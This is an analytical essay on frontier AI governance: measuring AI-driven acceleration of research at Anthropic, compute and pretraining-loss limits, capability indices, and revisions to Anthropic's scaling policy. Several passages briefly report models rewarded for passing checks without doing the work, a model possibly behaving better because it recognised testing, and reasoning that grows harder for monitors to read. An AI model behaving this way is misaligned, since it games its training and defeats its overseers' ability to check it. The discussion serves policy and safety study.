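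Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the redactions removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers move faster. That concern is sensible when the danger is faster AI progress, but it gives developers the most reason to withhold the best evidence about the threshold. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on redacted evidence.

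### What Anthropic has published

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives several measures of AI's part in its own research. Tom's Hardware reports these figures:

- Claude writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic adds to its products and systems.
- A typical engineer adds eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025.
- Claude succeeded at 76% of the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.
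- In a test that asks models to make training code run faster, Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled its speed in May 2025. Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

These changes are large, but none of them measures the pace of AI progress. More code doesn't always mean better code, and coding is only part of research. If researchers spend 40% of their time writing code and AI makes that part eight times as fast, coding drops to 5% of the original time. Everything else still takes 60%, so the whole job is only about 1.5 times as fast.

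Asking staff how much AI helps them is no more reliable. METR (2026) found that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the overall risk. The survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but mostly because of other evidence. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* urges Anthropic to define precisely what it thinks such productivity figures measure, and says it would be better for an outside body to collect them.

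Productivity and the pace of progress can also differ widely. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how productive researchers must be if AI has doubled the pace. Anthropic's example of ninefold growth shows how the argument works:

1. To reach 81-fold growth while computing power still grows threefold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold instead of threefold. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, they must improve three times as fast.
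2. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, and experiments don't increase, tripling the speed of algorithmic progress takes 3 × 3 = 9 times as much labour.
3. New ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more labour.

Cotra's estimate, which allows for a range of assumptions, is about ten times, but it is very uncertain. This is close to the 12-fold speedup that Anthropic staff have reported informally. But if labour mattered only half as much as experiments, the second step would take 27 times as much labour instead of nine.

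Under the same assumptions, doubling researchers' productivity would speed up overall progress by only about 20%, so version 3.1's clarification ruled out a much lower line. Anthropic said it had meant the higher line all along, but a reader who took version 3.0 to mean the lower one would have expected the company to act much earlier.

### Can a backward-looking measure give a warning?

Such a measure can take effect late. OpenAI's applies only after progress has been five times as fast as in 2024 for several months. If "several" means three, the company will have made 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace by the time it meets the condition. OpenAI's framework calls this a lagging indicator and pairs it with an earlier one, an AI agent that surpasses human research scientists.

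Anthropic had trouble recognising in time whether AI was accelerating research. Its public risk report in August 2026 put the speedup from AI at less than a factor of two. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company had become less confident in this judgement because models were reaching the top scores on its most concrete tests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

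METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But METR finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's threshold, which the review describes as an early warning. Most of the researchers involved at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

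*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared the documents for Anthropic's planned share offering and found that the company's position then changed within two weeks.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | First filing | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | This had already happened in the past, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
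| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model had not met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment | It had met the threshold, judging by "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress |

The last two statements are compatible because the system card is about one model and the filing is about the company's expected progress. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, had already concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

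Anthropic's policy covers a doubling in the pace of progress that it observes or expects, so the company could act on a forecast. Acting on a forecast is the best protection against delays in confirming a doubling, especially if the acceleration feeds on itself. Suppose the pace doubles every six months and an evaluator needs a year to confirm each doubling. By the time the evaluator confirms the first doubling, progress is already eight times as fast as it was at the start. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

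A forecast is harder to check than a measurement, though. Anthropic's filing does not specify which future models it means, how much faster Anthropic expects progress to become, or when. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it could not describe because of Anthropic's redactions. If a forecast can put a developer over the line, the developer can stay under it by forecasting slower progress, and outsiders won't know until later which forecast was more accurate. As one remedy, the developer could give its forecasts to an outside evaluator in advance, and the evaluator could later publish how accurate they were.

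A developer could also set a test trigger below the line, for example at 1.5 times the old pace. Anthropic accepts in its policy that it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards. But smaller accelerations take longer to detect, so a lower trigger on the same index gains less time than it seems to. The developer would also need earlier signs, such as how much research its models can finish without help. These are less closely tied to the pace of progress, but they can change before the next model is ready.

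### The specification problem

Researchers disagree about whether a line is a good idea. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at frontier AI companies and four had done so before. Nine were academics, from doctoral students to professors. Three worked elsewhere in industry and two at nonprofits.

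Twenty of the 25 named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But they were split on regulatory red lines, even though the study used the term loosely. Almost all favoured measures to make AI development more transparent. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep models with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use, out of public view.

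The study describes what researchers think and why, but it can't show how common each view is. The interviewers invited 182 people, and only about one in seven agreed to take part. Ten of the 25 participants came through personal contacts and recommendations. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at frontier companies, so a different mix of participants could have changed the balance of opinion. The interviews also took place before the acceleration that METR measured.

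One difficulty the study identifies is the specification problem. The more exactly a rule-maker defines a red line, the less closely the line matches the danger it is meant to represent.

The scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 said that no AI system should improve itself without explicit human approval. This rule would prohibit something close to what people fear, but it is hard to apply. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code under human direction, and the rule doesn't specify whether a person must approve each change, each experiment or only the whole project.

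A regulator could set the line at a share of code written by AI, say 90%. An auditor could check that share, but it is a poor measure of how much of the research AI directs. A company could cross the line by automating routine software while people still made every research decision, and another could stay below it while an AI system chose the most important experiments.

Anthropic's revisions alternated between these two faults. Its line for entry-level research work described something people could recognise but not easily test. The 1,000-fold figure was easier to calculate, but growth from new chips could meet it. The current version addresses this by requiring that automation be a plausible cause. This is closer to the danger, but it again depends on judgement.

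A rule-maker can reduce the problem by using an exact number only to start an investigation. For example, if progress on an agreed index reached 1.5 times its old pace, the developer would have to let outside evaluators examine its research and judge how much of it AI was doing. This would also suit the many researchers in the study who wanted transparency but had doubts about red lines. This approach would work only if the evaluators could publish enough of their evidence for others to check their conclusion.

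## Can a single measure of general capability serve as a limit?

Confirming that AI research has sped up takes months, and much of the evidence stays inside the companies. A rule-maker could instead limit each model's general capability, using a single number that covers biology, hacking, research and everything else. Laws already use one such number, the amount of computing used in training. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed another, which measures how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's chief science officer replied that it would work badly as a limit on its own.

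### Training compute

The EU's compute threshold is 10<sup>25</sup> operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10<sup>26</sup>, as the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

A developer can estimate the number of training operations before training begins. For a language model, it is roughly six times the number of weights used for each token, multiplied by the number of tokens in the training text. Training a model that uses 500 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is above the European threshold and below the American one. An inspector can check the figure against the hardware. If 50,000 chips each carry out 400 trillion useful operations a second for 60 days, the total is about 10<sup>26</sup>. (The model and hardware figures are invented.) This measure doesn't require anyone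 to judge whether a model helps "significantly", and a data centre of that size is hard to hide.

Compute is an imperfect measure of capability because better algorithms get more ability out of the same number of operations. If efficiency triples every year, a developer that needs 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train a model today could train an equally capable one with about 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> next year and 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> the year after. The American threshold would cover only the first of these models.

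On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, as IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the count includes the later stages of training. Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more, as Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply to that post.

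The total compute used in a single training run is no longer a good guide to what a model can do. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer could stay at the frontier in future without exceeding 10<sup>26</sup> operations in any single run. Compute still matters a great deal to companies, which need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning.

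This also makes compute less useful as a first filter, which is how Koessler and colleagues recommended using it. A first filter can catch harmless models and still work, but it fails if it misses the most capable ones. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended lowering the American threshold to 10<sup>25</sup>. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes its training is more efficient than theirs. If efficiency tripled every year, a tenfold cut would make up for about two years of progress, and then lawmakers would have to cut the threshold again. Each cut would also cover more developers with less efficient methods and weaker models.

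Better algorithms are an even bigger problem for international agreements that rely on monitoring data centres. As backslashN explains, one such proposal, Plan A, assumed developers could safely publish better algorithms because inspectors would monitor every cluster of chips large enough to exploit them. If a dangerous model needs far less computing than the proposal assumed, someone could train it on an unmonitored cluster.

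### What pretraining loss measures

A measure of what comes out of training avoids this problem. Language models go through pretraining first, in which they learn to predict the next token in an enormous quantity of text. Pretraining loss shows how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. For each token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next:

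loss = −ln(*p*)

A model that was certain of the right token would have a loss of zero. In this invented example, two models predict the same three tokens.

| Token | Model A's probability | Loss | Model B's probability | Loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 50% | 0.69 | 60% | 0.51 |
| Second | 25% | 1.39 | 50% | 0.69 |
| Third | 80% | 0.22 | 90% | 0.11 |
| Average | | 0.77 | | 0.44 |

Model B predicts better, so its average loss is lower. Perplexity expresses the average loss on another scale, as *e* raised to the power of that loss. Model A's perplexity is about 2.2, so its predictions are as uncertain on average as a choice between 2.2 equally likely tokens. Model B's perplexity is about 1.5. OpenAI uses "log-perplexity" to mean the average loss.

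A model needs to know more than grammar to reach low loss. Following the argument helps it predict the last line of a proof, and knowing what a program is for helps it predict the next line of code. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) treats prediction as equivalent to compression, because a good predictor needs to store only the parts of a text it could not have guessed. In Pachocki's view, pretraining produces most of a model's intelligence, and later methods mainly harness it.

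### OpenAI's proposal

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published this argument on 22 November 2026, along with loss values for 13 OpenAI models. He proposed that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to pass each limit until they reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. For instance, they might agree not to train a model with a loss below 0.70 until they could reliably detect a model that hides its reasoning. These limits are capability thresholds, not red lines, because a developer may pass each one after reaching its milestone.

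机器之心 lists several reasons for choosing loss. It sums up broad ability in one number. It does not hit a ceiling as quickly as ordinary tests, and it can signal abilities that nobody has thought to test. Developers can also measure it before the later reinforcement learning stage, which may carry its own risks.

OpenAI measures loss on a fixed sample of its internal source code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68. An unreleased OpenAI model had already reached 0.732 in November.

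The date when a limit at a loss of 0.70 would take effect depends on how fast loss keeps falling. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. OpenAI would take about two and a half months to go from 0.732 to 0.70 at the recent pace, and almost a year and a half at the old pace. Developers that wanted to reach a demanding milestone before the limit took effect might therefore have until early 2027 at the recent pace, or until 2028 at the old one.

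The acceleration itself is uncertain. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its sample of text is small (thezvi, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

Many early responses were favourable. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the post the most important thing the company had published in a while. Ajeya Cotra of METR called loss a natural measure for limits on the pace of development. A colleague, speaking personally, preferred loss to compute because much of the recent acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently. A compute threshold misses those gains, while loss captures them when they improve pretraining.

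The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a harder problem: nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI can now see that important mathematical results began at a loss of about 0.76, but nobody could have deduced that from the number beforehand. A limit at 0.70 is therefore a guess about where the next dangerous abilities will appear. A rule-maker setting a cyber threshold can at least describe an attack and ask what a model would need to carry it out.

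### The abilities that loss misses

Kaplan replied on 4 December and published Anthropic's own loss figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss "an excellent research tool", useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he finds three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

The most obvious is that loss does not change when a developer improves a model through reinforcement learning. To show this, Kaplan compares loss with scores on a capability index, the kind of measure METR used to estimate Anthropic's pace. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* is the best-known public example. Such an index assumes that each model has an ability *a*, each test has a difficulty *d*, and the chance of success depends on the gap between them:

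chance of success = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*k*(*a* − *d*)</sup>)

Here *k* determines how quickly the chance changes as the gap grows. If *k* is 0.05 (an invented value), a model with an ability of 130 has a 73% chance on a test of difficulty 110 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 150. Analysts find the abilities and difficulties that best fit the test results. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* points out that this works even when different models have taken different tests.

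Kaplan uses Anthropic's internal version of the index, known as AECI. 机器之心 reports these figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, scores 15.5 points higher. A limit that prohibited any loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279, but their scores rise from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5.

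Mowshowitz had made a similar point a few days earlier. According to OpenAI's figures, GPT-5.2 was hardly better at prediction than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released almost three years before. Apart from GPT-4.5, which was a larger model, nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from later stages of training.

This evidence rules out a limit based only on loss. It is less damaging to Pachocki's proposal, which by Kaplan's own account also includes "other measurements". It is still unclear whether loss is useful enough to be one of them, and its relation to general ability isn't stable even now. 机器之心 reports that METR found OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since early 2026 as before, while the Epoch index has not sped up nearly as much.

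### How a developer could adjust its loss

Kaplan also objects that, if loss became a limit, a developer that wanted to stay above 0.70 could make its model's loss look worse without making the finished product worse. For example, developers normally shrink each adjustment to the weights towards the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss. A developer could shrink the adjustments less, record a higher loss, and recover the difference during later training. It could also train the model partly on a goal other than predicting the next token, or let the format of the test text drift from that of the training text.

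Without meaning to cheat, a developer might choose whichever of two equally good training methods kept its model within a limit on loss. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a higher loss would cost the company almost nothing. To lower its score on a capability index, the company would have to sell a weaker product or lie about its results, and an auditor could catch that lie more easily than a convenient choice of training method.

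An auditor with access to the weights could solve part of the problem by finishing the last stretch of pretraining in the standard way and then measuring the loss. That would defeat the trick with the size of adjustments, but correcting for a model that learned by a different method from the start would be much harder.

### Would a limit on loss make development more dangerous?

Kaplan's most serious objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards reinforcement learning. A company that could not build a better pretrained model would take a smaller one and give it much more reinforcement learning. It might even move ordinary text prediction into this later stage, where the limit would not apply.

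Kaplan considers reinforcement learning the riskier way to make a model more capable. Anthropic uses thousands of tasks for it. If one of them rewards the wrong behavior, such as passing a software check without doing the work, heavy training reinforces that behavior. Such flawed tasks contributed to some recently reported alignment failures.

Anthropic also published results from automated alignment audits of four models that went through later training at the same time. A lower score means less misbehaviour.

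| Model, from weakest to strongest pretraining | Misalignment score |
|---|---:|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The scores fall steadily as pretraining improves, by 16% from the weakest model to the strongest. But four models from one company are little evidence for a general rule. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to recognise that it was being tested, so it may have scored well partly because it behaved better under testing. Kaplan accepts that the evidence is preliminary and, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), calls it circumstantial.

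OpenAI fears the opposite danger, that models will become harder to monitor as they get better at prediction. Developers monitor models partly by reading the reasoning that models write before answering. OpenAI has found that models can complete more tasks without written reasoning as their loss, or prediction error, falls, and that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning has become somewhat harder to read. Anthropic has seen a related change in Claude Mythos 5.1, which can control what it writes in its reasoning better than earlier models could.

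Kaplan acknowledges this danger but replies that better pretraining also improves the models that developers use as monitors. That helps only if monitors improve at least as fast as the models they check, and the audit scores do not test whether they do. Each company has identified a real danger, but neither has measured how the two dangers compare. It is therefore safest to pair a limit on pretraining with some limit on reinforcement learning, since a developer could otherwise expand the unrestricted stage to make up for the restricted one.

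### Why 0.25 at one company is not better than 0.76 at another

Anthropic's losses look much lower than OpenAI's, but the two sets of figures can't be compared at face value. Claude 1, from March 2023, has a loss of 0.313 and GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, has 0.761, yet Claude 1 is clearly not the better predictor.

Each company measures loss on its own source code, and some code is easier to predict than other code. Any model has a low loss on a file full of repeated patterns, but no model can predict a random password. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that the companies also use different units, so readers can compare only the shapes of the two curves. Both curves became much steeper in 2026. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, and an unreleased model reached 0.225 in November 2026.

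A limit on average loss per token can also treat equally good models differently, because developers split text into tokens in different ways. According to *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, GPT-3 had about 50,000 distinct tokens to choose from and GPT-4 about 100,000. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 30. The first splits the passage into 50 tokens, for an average loss of 0.60. The second splits it into 40 longer tokens, for an average of 0.75. A limit that stops models with an average loss below 0.70 would stop the first model and allow the second.

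The problem can arise even within one company. OpenAI switched to a new set of tokens with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published curve may not correct for the change. *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* (O’Shei, 2026) argues that this dependence on tokens and test data is a reason to reject loss as a limit altogether.

Part of the difficulty in comparing models by their loss is easy to fix. Developers could divide the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens, and an outside body could give every company the same unseen text. The body would have to keep the text secret, because a model that had trained on it would predict it too well. It would also have to choose a text that didn't favour any company's training data. If one company trained mostly on code and another mostly on books, a test on code would make the first company's model look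 more advanced.

Mowshowitz thinks the measure is useful even before anyone solves this, because the change from one model to the next at the same company matters most at first. That change can show whether a company is speeding up, but it isn't enough to set a common limit, because nobody knows which loss at Anthropic corresponds to a loss of 0.70 at OpenAI.

### What Kaplan proposes instead

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index for finished models, internal tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research and how involved people remain in it. Anthropic would share data with OpenAI and others. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies to test unreleased models, and both companies have promised to admit these evaluators. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier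 labs* offers further figures to track, on how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power.

Before Kaplan's reply, Mowshowitz had complained that Anthropic preferred capability tests but had not named a concrete alternative to loss. A capability index is a concrete alternative and includes the gains from reinforcement learning, but it has weaknesses that loss does not.

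An index can measure only what its tests cover, and developers have to keep adding harder tests as models outgrow the old ones. A text that no model can predict perfectly remains useful as a test for longer. A company can also choose which tests go into its index. According to the notes titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version draws on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's public ones. Anthropic also used its best internal set-up to test Claude but the public set-up to test OpenAI's models, which may partly explain why GPT-6.2 Astra's 176.4 is below Fable 5.2's 179.4.

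A rising score also doesn't show why models are improving. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of short posts begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's scores on the public index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later, whereas METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI doing more of the research. A limit on capability would apply in either case, but the steps companies would need to take to slow down would depend on the cause.

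### Limits relative to human ability

A limit could also be set by comparison with human ability instead of by a test score. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up this approach in an essay on 30 November 2026. The public can understand "better than any human expert" much more easily than a loss of 0.70 or an index score of 180. Such a limit also keeps its meaning when developers change their tokens, tests or training methods.

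Models reach human ability at different times on different tasks. They already outperform experts with doctorates at troubleshooting written laboratory protocols, but when models designed AI evaluations, METR's researchers found none of them useful. A limit at "human level" would have to specify which tasks count, whether the comparison is with an average person or the best specialist, and how much time and money each side may spend, which would turn it into a list of separate limits. OpenAI's 2025 framework avoids some of this difficulty by naming one occupation. It sets a Critical threshold at AI that surpasses every human research scientist.

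### What a general limit adds to lines for specific dangers

A general measure is most useful for dangers that nobody has thought to test, which red lines for specific dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks don't cover. A large fall in loss or a jump in an index score shows that a model may have gained new abilities, even if nobody knows which. Developers can also track loss during pretraining, while they can still stop, whereas most tests for specific dangers need a finished model.

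A limit on general capability also suits the danger that AI will improve itself without adequate human oversight, which both Pachocki and Kaplan want to prevent. This danger depends on the model's broad ability and on how well people can supervise it, so it makes sense to tie progress in ability to progress in supervision, as Pachocki proposes.

For a known danger, a specific line is much better than a general limit. A developer that learns its model can break into a defended network knows which users to check and which requests to block, but if it learns only that the model has reached a loss of 0.70, it does not know whether to protect against biological weapons, hackers or neither. A general limit also holds back medicine and mathematics along with dangerous abilities, so setting it in the wrong place does a lot of harm.

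General measures can miss dangerous specialised models. A biological design tool trained on genetic sequences would be terrible at predicting OpenAI's source code and would do badly on most of the tests in an index, yet it might help an expert design a dangerous virus. O'Shei similarly notes that loss can't show what a model will do as an agent with access to other software.

The best use of a general measure is therefore to decide when to run the specific tests. A developer could repeat its tests for weapons, hacking and automated research every time its loss fell by 0.02. That would have meant testing about every 11 months at OpenAI's pace from 2022 to 2025, and every seven weeks at its pace in 2026. A trigger based on loss alone would have missed the step from GPT-4o to o1, so the developer should also test whenever its index score rises by, say, five points. A developer could still adjust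 its loss to delay the tests, but it would gain much less than by evading a limit that stopped it from building the model.

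## What happens when a model reaches a line, and can the developer move it?

When tests show that a model has crossed a line, or cannot rule it out, the developer must follow its policy or change it. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies use thresholds in two ways. Some, such as Meta, promise to stop developing a model that reaches a threshold, or not to release it. Others, including Anthropic and OpenAI, set a series of thresholds, each requiring stronger safeguards than the last. These developers can continue only if they can build the next set of safeguards in time. Anthropic decided that it could not promise to do that and rewrote its policy in February 2026. OpenAI reached its highest threshold six months later.

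### Anthropic's original promise

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, matched levels of capability with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. The company promised to pause if a model was about to reach the next level and the safeguards were not ready. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), traces how this promise changed.

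Anthropic's promise to pause had an exception from the start. The company could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. The second version of the policy, from October 2024, widened the exception. Under it, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers thought the promise was binding.

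Anthropic also moved some of its lines in these years, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). In October 2024 it turned its threshold for autonomous replication into a "checkpoint". A model that reached it would get more testing but would no longer automatically need stronger safeguards, because Anthropic had decided that the level of ability it had first chosen did not require them. It also dropped a fixed sixfold safety buffer, arguing that nobody could yet say how large a buffer should be.

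In May 2025, the month it first applied its Level 3 safeguards, Anthropic narrowed them so they no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic reasoned that the danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the model's filters, and that few employees would be capable of theft. All three changes had plausible reasons, but they also made the policy easier to satisfy.

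The policy still changed what the company did. Anthropic's researchers prioritized Constitutional Classifiers, filters that block dangerous questions about weapons, largely because the policy required resistance to jailbreaks. Much of the rest of the company also had to help. Engineers had to build the filters into the product, other staff had to handle complaints about harmless requests being blocked, and partners that sold access to Claude had to run the same filters. Without a written requirement, some of these teams would probably have put other work first.

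### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It dropped the promise to pause and separated the steps Anthropic will take regardless of its rivals from the steps it thinks every developer should take. The table uses the thresholds in version 3.4.

| Threshold | What Anthropic will do alone | What it recommends to all developers |
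|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Keep safeguards at least as strong as Level 3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Extend those safeguards to more uses and advise policymakers on early detection | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Report on the models' abilities and behaviour, and on how it monitors them | Make a strong argument that the models will not commit sabotage that makes a global catastrophe much more likely |
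| Automated research | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work and test the models' alignment | Protect the models against the most capable states and against insiders, including the chief executive |

Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards, which it could weaken if its rivals had none. It now starts with weaker ones, and will strengthen them if its rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic did not remove any safeguard already in place when it made this change.

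Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models in two situations. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. In the second, every competitor with such a model can show that the risk is contained, and Anthropic will wait until it can match them. Neither is likely at present. GPT-6.2 Astra scored only three points below Claude Fable 5.2 on Anthropic's own capability index, so Anthropic can hardly be sure of a long lead. Since April 2026 the policy has also made clear that Anthropic may pause in other cases, but it does not specify any.

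Anthropic publishes two kinds of document in place of the old requirements. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists nonbinding goals that the company intends to be ambitious but achievable, and Anthropic grades its own progress on them. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, covers all public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. In each report, Anthropic has to estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards, say which thresholds its models have crossed, and explain why the benefits justify going ahead.

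In November 2026, for example, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its threshold for automated research. Under version 3.4, it then had to publish a risk report with outside review and do the security and monitoring work in the table, but it did not have to stop.

### Why Anthropic gave up the promise to pause

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If it paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. The policy states that this situation "has not yet arisen".

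A single company also could not achieve some of the safeguards alone. Staff generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed thieves once models reached the higher thresholds, which Anthropic's leaders thought could happen within two years. Level 4 on RAND's scale for this kind of security is meant to stop state-level attackers. Williams and Freund report that Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, considers Level 5 impossible at present. A company that tried to reach such a standard in two years might have to slow down so much that it would effectively be pausing.

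Anthropic had also found its thresholds more ambiguous than it expected. It had originally assumed that tests would at some point show clearly that a model had become dangerous. Nine months after Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, further work had still not shown that the risk was high. A company that halts while the risk is this unclear has little evidence to persuade its rivals or a government that a halt is needed.

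Finally, the burdensome consequences of crossing a line gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed. A staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 shows how this could affect a judgement. Anthropic asked 16 technical employees whether, with three months of improvements to its tools, the model could probably replace an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic followed up with the five more optimistic employees, who had either had an easier threshold in mind or became more pessimistic on reflection. It then reported that none of the 16 believed the model could do the job. Checking surprising answers was sensible, but Anthropic did not question the other eleven in the same way, so it would have missed any mistakes in the opposite direction.

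Version 3.0 reduces this pressure because declaring a crossing now burdens the company much less. That should make the company's reports more honest, but declaring a crossing also protects people less.

### The critics and the replies

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They worry most that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. If Anthropic had broken a promise to pause, it would have faced public scrutiny and perhaps new regulation. They doubt it would face the same reaction if it used a risk report to admit to a high risk and then justify the release.

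They still prefer the new policy to the alternatives. If Anthropic had kept its promise and paused, it would have fallen behind. If it had kept the promise and used the exception, it would have been tempted to argue that its model added little risk, even if it added a lot. Openly dropping the promise at least told the public what to expect. Their preference depends on believing that Anthropic was never likely to pause. Someone who thought the company might have paused would conclude that the change gave up something valuable.

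Other critics feel misled. Several argued in online discussions of the new policy that a promise is worthless if the company can rewrite it as soon as it becomes expensive. One recalled Anthropic employees saying, more than a dozen times, that the policy bound the company. Defenders answer that they wanted to push companies to build safeguards, try out rules that governments could later adopt, and spread knowledge of the risks, and that a voluntary pause was never the aim. Early descriptions of such policies did include escape clauses. The defenders' account of the written plans is fair, but it does not address the complaint about what employees told people. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic let a false impression stand.

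The two sides also disagree about what a pause would achieve. Critics think that if a leading company stopped work despite serious harm to its own business, governments could not easily dismiss the warning. Defenders expect that, in the current political climate, the company would look alarmist while its rivals found it easier to raise money and recruit. They also think a proposal for everyone to stop is more convincing from a company that is winning. As of February, no leading developer had tried a long pause, so neither side had a real case to cite.

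Critics also dispute the idea that the world is safer if careful companies stay in the lead. A developer that drops its restraints to keep up with a reckless rival becomes less careful, so there is less reason to want it in the lead. Anthropic can reply that it kept its existing safeguards and gave up only promises about future ones, but that reply will weaken if models become too capable for those safeguards.

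Williams and Freund instead conclude from the argument about competition that if one company can't solve the problem alone, Anthropic should push harder for regulation that binds all companies. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitments but not the reports.

### OpenAI reaches Critical

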